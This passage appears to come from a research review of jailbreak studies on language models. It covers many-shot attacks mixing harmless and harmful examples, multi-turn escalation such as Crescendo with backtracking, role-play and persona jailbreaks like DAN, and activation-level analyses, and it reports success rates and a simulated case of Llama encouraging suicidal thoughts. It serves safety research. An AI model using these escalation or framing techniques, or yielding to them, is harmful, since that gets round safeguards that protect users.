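Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot. With this instruction and harmful examples in the context, all six models refused nearly everything until the context was close to its maximum. At 256 examples, no model answered more than 10% of the requests. At 512, Qwen2.5-7B answered 92%, Llama-3.1-70B 78% and Qwen2.5-14B 22%. The largest Qwen model answered 4%, and the two smaller Llama models still refused everything.

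Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B changed suddenly without the secret role. Both models may handle text badly near the limit of their context windows. But these contexts contained hundreds of harmful examples, so we would also expect this result from belief updating past a tipping point. The cleanest test of length would combine harmless filler with the ordinary instruction, and the published results don't include it.

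In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) placed harmful requests inside long harmless text, which raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 23.7% to 58.8%. Text unrelated to the request had much less effect than text on its topic, so content mattered in this study too.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

A study from June 2026 tests the explanations more directly. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, put two kinds of example into the same context. In both, the assistant helps, but in one the request is harmless and in the other it is harmful. They set out three hypotheses about which examples matter:

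- **Total count.** The model learns that the assistant complies, so harmless and harmful examples have the same effect.
- **Harmful count.** The model already answers harmless requests, so seeing it do so is no news. Only harmful examples count.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds count, but differently. Harmless examples can either increase compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

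They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B. Each model received 1,404 harmful requests twice per condition, with different examples drawn each time. The examples appeared as earlier turns of a chat, without a secret role. A classifier called WildGuard labeled refusals, and all other replies counted as compliance, including those too vague or mistaken to help anyone.

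In the first experiment, Dai and Patel fixed the total number of examples at values from 4 to 128 and varied the share that was harmful. If only the total mattered, the harmful share would not affect compliance. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. GPT-OSS hardly responded to any examples, so its results are only weak evidence against the idea that only the total matters. In a version of the experiment that used harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, the harmful share had no significant effect on GPT-OSS's compliance.

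The harmless rewrites had the same sentence structure as the harmful requests and a similar length, yet the other three models still distinguished between them. These models also distinguished the harmful requests from a further set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The topic or length of the examples therefore can't account for the difference, and these models were responding to whether the assistant had helped with something harmful.

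The second experiment kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. To measure their effect, Dai and Patel fitted this equation:

log(odds of compliance) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. β₂ is zero under the harmful-count hypothesis, positive if there is amplification, and negative if there is dilution. The last column of the table shows what β₂ implies for a model that complies half the time and then receives 63 harmless examples as well.

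| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | A 50% rate would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.8% | −0.178 | 32% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 30% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 53% |

Harmless examples clearly weakened the attack on Llama and Gemma. For OLMo, the coefficient was too small to distinguish from zero. They slightly strengthened the attack on GPT-OSS, an effect that was statistically significant in an analysis of about 42,000 replies but would make little practical difference.

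The dilution in Llama could be large. When 16 of 64 examples were harmful, the model complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no examples, even though the context was much longer.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples cue these models' usual "helpful and harmless" character. Training may partly explain why the same examples leave OLMo unaffected. OLMo's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate good replies. The resulting version showed amplification, with a β₂ of +0.092, enough to raise a 50% rate to 59% in the same calculation. The effect vanished after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and a final stage of reinforcement learning didn't bring it back.

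Imitation training alone may teach a model to be generally cooperative, so that more cooperation in the context also makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Preference training may separate general cooperation from harmful compliance. The result comes from one family of models, and Dai and Patel leave open whether the two are separate inside the model.

They also changed the order of the examples. With 32 of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came immediately before the request. Compared with putting them first, this raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Compliance was no higher with them in the middle than with them first, so the last part of the context seems to matter most. The order made little difference in GPT-OSS.

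Llama can learn the format of the examples and still refuse to help. When every example answer began with the same neutral word, it copied that opening in 87% of its refusals. Gemma, however, almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused.

### Why the two studies disagree about Llama

In Dai and Patel's tests, Llama-3.1-8B complied more often after harmful examples than after harmless ones. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in the same model. Their harmless examples raised the attack success rate from 2% to as much as 22%, while their main set of harmful examples never raised it above 10%. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

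The most obvious difference between the two studies is the secret role. With that instruction, a cooperative assistant in the examples could look like one that has accepted the role, whereas without it the same examples show an ordinary assistant doing its job. Harmless examples might therefore push the model in opposite directions in the two studies.

The choice of requests also limits what each study could find. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models refused at the start, so Llama's compliance rate began near zero and could hardly fall. Dai and Patel used a broader set, and Llama complied with a third of it before seeing any examples, so they could detect a decrease. The increase Kim and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B is also small in absolute terms, since 22% of 50 requests is 11.

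A third difference is in the harmful examples, which almost never worked for Kim and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, although Ma and colleagues reached a 45% success rate on the same model with 64 examples. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, and suggest that such examples may be less effective than new ones from a model without safety training. Their layout may also have contributed, because it marks the speakers with plain labels, while Dai and Patel used real chat turns. Ackerman and Panickssery found that many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed when made-up labels replaced the usual ones. If Kim and colleagues' harmful examples were unusually weak, harmless ones could outperform them without being very effective.

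Kim and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. They found that harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as expected, on Llama-3.1-8B before its instruction training, so training appears to have reversed the order. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, and a model trained to resist long runs of harmful exchanges might not resist harmless ones. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Dai and Patel also tested the trained version and found that harmful examples still worked better.

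These differences all occur together, so the two studies can't show which one is responsible. Dai and Patel's result is the better guide for a chat model without a jailbreak instruction, because their design is closer to that situation and they used about 28 times as many requests. But their contexts didn't reach the lengths at which Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B suddenly became easier to jailbreak. They cut each example to 2,000 characters, so 128 examples come to at most 256,000 characters, or very roughly 70,000 tokens.

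### Which explanation fits which result

Belief updating best explains how behaviour changes with the number of examples. Unlike the other two explanations, it predicts the S-shaped curve and the effect of steering on the tipping point. It also explains why compliance rises with the share of harmful examples when their total number stays the same.

This account has more trouble explaining dilution. Suppose the model is weighing whether the conversation involves an ordinary assistant or one that will answer anything. Both would answer a harmless question, so a harmless example shouldn't favour either. That is the harmful-count hypothesis, which fits OLMo. Dilution requires harmless exchanges to be more typical of the ordinary assistant, perhaps because conversations with the other kind contain mostly harmful requests. Amplification requires them to be more typical of the assistant that will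 answer anything. The account can describe all three outcomes once they are known, but no one could have used the formula from Bigelow and colleagues to predict which model would show which.

Implicit optimisation is consistent with how a harmful request moves across the model's internal representation, and it gives a reason to expect examples of bad behaviour to act like training on bad behaviour. It also fits the amplification in the early version of OLMo, where more cooperative examples produced more cooperation. It does not yet predict how many examples an attack needs.

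Both formulas add up contributions that would be the same with the examples in any order, so neither explains the strong effect of the last few examples. Explaining it requires something extra, such as a rule that gives recent text more weight.

Of the three explanations, only length alone could explain why 128,000 tokens of mock Latin would undo the refusals of Llama-3.1-70B. It doesn't explain why essays of the same length mostly failed to do so, why Llama-3.1-8B resisted both, or why adding harmless examples made Llama and Gemma refuse more often. Some models seem to become unreliable in long contexts, and what happens then depends on the model, the instruction and the text.

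## How can a real conversation lead a model to an unsafe answer step by step?

A conversation can lead a model to an unsafe answer when each message asks for slightly more than the last and builds on what the model has already written. No single message has to look harmful. The attacker doesn't need to make up earlier turns, so this works on an ordinary chat website, unlike the basic many-shot attack. In recent tests, several models that refused nearly every harmful request in a single message gave unsafe answers much more often in conversations, partly because a conversation gives the attacker more tries.

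### Gradual escalation

The best-known multi-turn attack is Crescendo, described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). The attacker first asks a general, harmless question about a subject related to their goal. They then repeatedly ask the model to expand on something in its last answer, moving a little closer to the goal with each message. They rarely have to name the goal, because a late message can refer back to something the model brought up.

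Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They suggest that Crescendo works because models follow patterns and give a lot of weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. The point about recent text fits Dai and Patel's finding that the last few examples in a context have the strongest effect, although those examples were openly harmful and Crescendo's early turns are not.

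On the evidence account from the earlier sections, each helpful reply makes the next one more likely and each refusal makes it less likely, so small steps help by keeping refusals rare. When the model did refuse, the Microsoft team usually edited the refused message and sent it again, which they call backtracking. The new exchange replaces the failed one, so the refusal no longer makes a helpful reply less likely. If a chat service didn't allow editing, they started a new conversation.

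The team tried ten tasks by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of those, a separate filter in Google's Gemini service reacted to the finished text. The tasks ranged from drug synthesis to a short story with a knife fight and a rant full of swearing, so the total is less alarming than it looks. The researchers also allowed themselves up to four attempts per task, not counting the edited messages. The total therefore counts combinations that worked at least once, and gives little indication of how likely a single attempt was to succeed.

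They also built a tool that automates the attack. One model writes the messages, and GPT-4 judges the replies. On a subset of the AdvBench requests, the tool outperformed four other methods, including many-shot jailbreaking, by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

### What the earlier turns change inside the model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a later study that shares two authors with the Crescendo paper, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of the earlier turns in a model's activations. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that uses extra training to change how the model represents harmful text internally, so that it breaks off when it starts to produce any.

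The researchers first collected the activations for thousands of harmless and harmful replies to single requests. For each of the two models, they trained a small classifier on these activations to label each token as harmless or harmful. Both were more than 99% accurate on new examples. The researchers then gave the model the same final, unsafe reply from a successful Crescendo conversation, first with only the last user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. Each time, they counted how many of the reply's tokens the classifier labelled harmful.

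The share generally fell as the team added earlier turns, usually dropping sharply with the second-to-last turn. With the full conversation, the activations for most of the reply looked more like those for harmless text. When the team replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the activations for the same words moved closer to those for harmful text.

This suggests that Crescendo works differently from a jailbreak that only suppresses refusal. In the work by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, a jailbreak could stop a model from refusing a request that it still represented as harmful. In a Crescendo conversation, the representation of harm seems to weaken, so there is less to trigger a refusal. However, the two studies measured different things, since Zhao's group looked at requests and Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the reply.

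The in-depth analysis covers only five conversations, all chosen because the attack had succeeded. In one of them, about firearms, the sharp drop didn't appear. The classifiers were trained on single exchanges, so their accuracy on those may not carry over to long conversations. Some of the shift could come from the conversation format rather than a change in how the model represents the reply's harmfulness.

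The researchers pasted the whole conversation, except the final reply, into a single user message, which removed the markers that label the assistant's turns. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The content of the earlier text mattered far more than who had supposedly written it, which is evidence against the idea that a model trusts text because it wrote it. Crescendo still needs the model to write its own side of the conversation, but mainly because the attacker doesn't start with that material.

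The study also shows that protection against single requests may not carry over to conversations. In automated tests on ten harmful goals, with 20 attacks per goal, 54.2% of Crescendo attacks on the hardened model succeeded, only slightly fewer than on the ordinary one, so the defence offered little protection against them. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The turns alone can't account for the whole gap, because the figures come from different tests and each Crescendo attack had up to ten turns and ten backtracks.

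### How often recent models give way

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (December 2025) tested ten models with an attack called TEMPEST, which runs up to six conversations in parallel for each request. It drops the conversations that are going badly and adapts to how the model resists. Each conversation lasts up to five turns, and the attack stops at the first success.

The paper's count of 1,000 harmful behaviours comes from putting the same 100 requests to each of the ten models. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded. The last column gives the average number of messages sent to the model per request, including those in abandoned conversations.

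| Model | ASR | Messages sent per request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

Among the models with an ASR of 96% or more, Cogito 2.1 took about 28 times as many messages as Mistral Large 3, a difference the ASR alone doesn't show. Young reports that successful conversations with these models lasted between one and four turns on average. Those averages leave out abandoned branches, which is how GLM-4.6 can average two turns and still need 24 messages per request.

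Mistral Large 3 complied with every request on the first message. TEMPEST is designed as a multi-turn attack, but it needed only one turn against this model, so its 100% success rate provides no evidence about gradual escalation.

The rates may also be somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the replies, and was one of the models tested. Llama Guard 3, an independent classifier, agreed with its verdicts in 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. In 74 of the 106 disagreements, DeepSeek had labeled the reply harmful and Llama Guard had not. Young concedes that this may overstate the attack's success but says it strengthens the findings. It would weaken them, because the attack would be less effective than reported.

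Cisco's May 2026 study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), covers better-known commercial models. It put 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across them. It tested the models through their APIs, without the filters that a finished product might add. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits commercially when models appear to need extra protection. This table shows seven of the 15 models.

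| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 did clearly better than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn test, so a buyer who saw only those results would choose it. In the multi-turn test, however, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded about three times as often as those on Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest success rate of all 15 models. All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts, so conversation doesn't always make a model less safe.

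Those reversals are hard to interpret, though. The Cisco team chose many of its prompts because they were known to work, and it sorts the single-turn and multi-turn tests into different categories, so the two columns may differ in what the attacker asked for as well as in the number of turns. Each model also faced fewer than 500 multi-turn attacks, which makes a rate near 13% uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction. Seven of the 15 models have rates between 11% and 17%, so their order means little.

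Conley and Chang also calculate the multi-turn rate over individual attacks rather than whole conversations. A conversation contains nearly five attacks on average, so the chance that it contains at least one unsafe answer could be higher than the table suggests.

Crescendo was the least successful of the five strategies Cisco compared, with a success rate of 20.0% across all models, while role-play was the most successful at 29.9%. The differences between models were far larger. For every strategy, the success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

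Both studies found lower rates in models that reason before they reply. The rate was 97% for Kimi K2 and 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was about half as high with reasoning on. The Kimi result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two models were released separately and their training may differ in other ways. Young also cites an attack on the visible reasoning that cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. Reasoning seems to help against general multi-turn attacks, but it also gives attackers something new to manipulate.

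Newer models still vary widely in how well they resist multi-turn attacks. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) reports results for X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan and revise the conversation. It succeeded within five turns on 13.8% of 159 HarmBench requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, 46.5% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.5% of those to the older Llama-3.3-70B. Continuing the failed conversations for another five turns raised the figures to 22.0%, 54.7% and 90.6%.

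### Do the turns matter, or only the extra tries?

A longer conversation helps an attacker both because the earlier turns change the context and because each additional message gets another randomly sampled response, which could be unsafe. A test that compares a whole conversation with one single-turn attempt can't separate these two effects.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and only 35% of the time with one. This comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from gradual steering, because five turns also give the attack more chances to succeed. If every request had a 35% chance of success on each try, five separate tries without any conversation would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). In practice, separate tries would probably gain less than this because some requests are harder than others.

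A fairer design is to allow one attempt of each kind. *MultiBreak* (2026) did this by having a tool called ADV-LLM write single-turn attacks for the same harmful goals as its multi-turn conversations. The conversations succeeded more often. Restarts can't explain this result, but the size of the advantage depends on how good ADV-LLM's prompts are.

*M2S* (2025) cites earlier research in which people attacking over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-turn attacks on strong defences succeeded on less than 10%. This comparison has the same problem, because the people had human judgement as well as more turns.

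Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured the effect of extra tries on five multi-turn attacks. Each attack first ran with the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 messages. Then all five ran under the same limits of at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers also checked the results with three different judges. The table shows the results on GPT-5.

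| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Limited tries, own judge | Limited tries, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

With its original settings, Chain of Attack appears to be more than three times as effective as Crescendo. Under the strictest conditions, Crescendo is more effective. Chain of Attack looked strong mostly because it was allowed many tries and scored by a lenient judge.

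Under the tighter limits, Crescendo's success rate changed by about five points or less on each of the four models tested, rising slightly on three of them, while ActorBreaker's fell by 20 to 36 points. Crescendo is therefore the best candidate for an attack that works through the conversation itself. However, the limits still allowed some retries, and the study compares multi-turn attacks only with one another. A full answer would also require a comparison with a single-turn attack that uses the same number of messages, the same requests and the same judges.

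In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message generator repeatedly with random sampling, so that one fixed strategy produced a different conversation each time. They compared it with X-Teaming's generator, which planned a new strategy for each run. Crescendo's success rate rose faster in the first few runs, but the two eventually reached about the same rate, which suggests that random variation within one strategy can be about as effective as changing strategies.

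Wei and colleagues asked how much of a successful conversation the attacker could have left out. They deleted the earliest user messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model wrote fresh replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that still gets the original result, within a small tolerance. Dividing it by the full number of messages gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that the attack needed every message.

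For 111 successful five-turn conversations produced by X-Teaming, the average ratio was 0.51, so roughly the last two or three messages were enough. In two-turn conversations, the ratio is 0.5 if the second message alone is enough and 1 if both are needed. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for another attack, TROJail, so the second message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's conversations and 64% of TROJail's.

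The first message may still have helped the attacker find the second, because the attacker reads the model's replies before deciding what to ask next. Wei and colleagues stress that a message can be unnecessary in the rerun and still have been necessary for the search.

Chance also complicates the measurement. Rerunning each shortened conversation produces a new random output, and the method picks the shortest conversation that matches the original score. Suppose the deleted messages made no difference, and every rerun had a 20% chance of matching the original score, whatever its length. With one rerun for each length from one to five messages, and leaving out conversations where no rerun matched, the average ratio would also be 0.51. The published average therefore isn't enough to show that the last few messages are responsible for the attack's success, or that the earlier ones matter at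 all. The researchers recommend repeated reruns to make the estimates more reliable, which would help settle the question.

The pasted-conversation test from Bullwinkel and colleagues is more informative because it kept the text and removed only the turns. If the attack generally works as one long message, the back-and-forth isn't essential once the text exists. *M2S* goes further by rewriting multi-turn attacks as compact single prompts. A real conversation is useful to an attacker largely because it produces a context the model will respond to, and the attacker learns from each reply what to try next. The changes in Llama's activations suggest that the content of that context has an effect of its own, but no study described here reliably measures how much of the success rate it explains.

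### Long conversations without an attacker

A conversation can escalate without anyone planning it. A person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, return to the same painful subject many times, and gradually say more, while the model's sympathetic replies build up in the context.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

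Since the weights stay fixed, "degrade" can only mean that the growing context comes to outweigh the training. The statement omits how often this happened, how long the conversations were, and whether their length or their content was the cause. The experiments with filler text described earlier suggest that length alone has no consistent effect.

Two months later, OpenAI published its first figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations, which were based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail on them. It also reports that an October version of GPT-5 was safer than earlier models when long conversations included requests for self-harm instructions, and that its safety held up better as the conversations went on.

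This is encouraging because the test was deliberately hard. For the same reason, it doesn't tell us how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use, as OpenAI says of its tests of this kind. It is also uncertain what counts as a good reply. Clinicians who rated the model's replies to sensitive messages agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Even a small failure rate can affect many people, because OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

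A related problem arises when a request looks ordinary by itself but means something different after earlier signs of distress or violent intent. A model can fail here by giving the earlier conversation too little weight. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that new training and safeguards improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

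Those percentages are hard to judge without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and the second would leave a far safer product. In another update on its mental-health work, OpenAI says it has developed tests that simulate extended conversations of this kind. All of these are OpenAI's tests of its own models, and an outside researcher would need the conversations and scoring rules to check them.

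## Why does role-play weaken refusals?

Developers train models to follow instructions, including instructions to play a part, and a model has to break character to refuse a request. In small open models, activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests inside a role-play prompt, but the difference affects the reply much less than it does without role-play. Recent Claude models almost always resist well-known role-play templates, but they are less reliable when an attacker writes a new framing for each request.

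### Characters, scenes and claimed purposes

A role-play jailbreak puts a harmful request inside a frame, usually without hiding the request itself. The attacker may assign the model a character without rules, such as a criminal or an unrestricted AI. They may write a scene in which someone has to explain what the model would refuse to explain to the user. Or they may claim a professional purpose, such as research, training or a security test. Many attacks combine these frames.

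The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a prompt that ChatGPT users began sharing in December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release. They used it to make the model play an AI with no restrictions. OpenAI updated its models and users wrote new versions of the prompt, and this continued through 2023. Researchers still include DAN-style prompts in their tests.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the success of such attacks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict, but an attacker can write a prompt that forces the model to fail at one of them. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt dictates how the reply should begin. The model tends to obey because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply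 has begun that way, it tends to continue in the same vein. An instruction to stay in character creates a similar conflict. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of an educational or research purpose in the same category.

*Jailbroken* also describes mismatched generalisation, in which models learn language and reasoning from a much wider range of text than their safety training covers. A strange enough scene may be unlike anything in the safety training. If poor coverage is the problem, developers can add role-play to that training. If the goals conflict, the added examples also have to teach the model when to drop the role and when to keep playing.

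### Why developers can't simply ban it

A model that refused all role-play would be much less useful, because novelists write villains, teachers stage historical debates, and security teams simulate attackers. A filter that looks for the role-play frame can easily block these harmless requests. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained small classifiers to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. When the training data contained only plain requests, the classifiers for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template. Adding harmless requests in templates to the training data fixed this for both models. In another model, RWKV-6, a DAN template had the opposite effect, and the classifier caught every harmful request in plain form but none inside the template.

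A ban on personas would also be hard to define, because the default assistant is itself a persona, one of the many characters a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellows programme looked for that character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, and averaged the activations for each character. These averages differed most along one direction, with fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

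The assistant axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for the characters that the model fully played. Lu and colleagues also added this direction to the activations of pretrained models that had not been trained as assistants. When these models completed sentences about their own job, they then described supportive work, such as therapy or consulting, more often. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining. This fits the belief-updating account, in which the context is evidence about who is answering.

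### What happens when a model leaves the assistant role

Lu and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 combinations of a persona and a question, drawn from persona jailbreaks that Rusheb Shah and colleagues published in 2023. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone.

This gap reflects more than lost refusals. Without a persona, the rate is low partly because some questions, such as how to put pressure on businesses that damage the environment, get harmless answers instead of refusals. With a persona, some of the harmful answers are bigoted opinions that suit the character, which is a different kind of failure from giving dangerous instructions.

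The steering results are better evidence that the assistant persona matters. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the assistant end of the axis, harmful answers became much rarer, even though the prompts stayed the same. The models usually redirected the user to something harmless, and refusals increased only slightly in some models.

Leaving the assistant role doesn't by itself make a model harmful. In another test, a model first played a character and then received an unrelated harmful question. The model's distance from the assistant role correlated with harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant role, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

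A model can also drift away from the assistant role without an attack. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant role when discussing coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one simulation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Persona drift is therefore one possible cause of the failures in long, emotional conversations described earlier, though simulated users may not behave like real ones.

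The drift seems to depend more on the latest user message than on a build-up over earlier turns. That message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model would move from its previous reply. In one case, Qwen began a conversation as a broker of inside information and consistently answered unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. The role was still in the context, but the more recent requests had made an assistant's answer more natural.

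To keep a model in its usual role, the researchers used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation at one layer, v is the assistant axis (scaled to length 1), and τ is the lowest position on the axis that the researchers allow. If h·v, the activation's position on the axis, is above τ, nothing changes. If τ is 5 and h·v is 2, the formula adds 3v to bring the position up to 5. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' total score on four tests of ability. A 60% cut from the rates above would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the answers harmful.

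### Recognising harm without refusing

A role-play prompt could keep the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, or it could prevent a refusal even when the model recognizes the harm. To distinguish these, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same role-play wrapper. The four wrappers presented the task as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical research.

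Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and the test set, and at most 10.4% on average with one. The wrappers may not account for the entire drop, because every model except Gemma also received a standard system message with the plain requests but not with the wrapped ones.

The researchers then compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests in two places. One was the request itself. The other was the set of tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which the model reads just before it begins to write. If **r** is the average difference without the wrapper and **δ** is the difference with it, then

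score = (**δ** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

A score of 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains along the original direction. In three of the models, for AdvBench requests refused without the wrapper but answered with it, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model refused even with the wrapper, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30.

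So a signal of harm was still present when the models processed the request, but little of it remained when they began to answer. This agrees with the findings of Zhao and colleagues described earlier.

Those scores are only correlations. To test for causation, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The researchers recorded the output of three heads in layer 15 when the prompt had no fictional scenario, then inserted it while the model processed the same request with the scenario. This cut harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6) on 258 requests they had not used to choose the heads. Editing random groups of heads had no comparable effect.

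The edit left the prompt unchanged, so these heads must account for much of the scenario's effect, at least in the security-exercise wrapper tested. They don't account for all of it, because the reverse edit raised compliance by only 20.5 points. The researchers also report that another edit restored refusal to 100% in some settings, but they built and tested that edit on the same requests, so this result is much weaker evidence.

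The assigned character raised harmful compliance less than the other parts of the role-play wrapper did. Chowdhury and colleagues split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and its output. On average, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised compliance by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points, though by then compliance had less room to rise.

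When the researchers shifted the activations to cancel the scenario's effect, refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edits made the models more likely to refuse in general but did not restore their ability to tell which requests to refuse.

### Changing the persona directly

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a compliant persona to a model's activations without changing the harmful requests. They found the persona's direction by comparing a model's activations under instructions to answer everything fully with those under instructions to withhold information. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along this direction at layer 20 and gave it 313 harmful requests. In some runs, they then removed the direction at the same layer or a later one.

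| Change to the activations | Refused | Harmful reply | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

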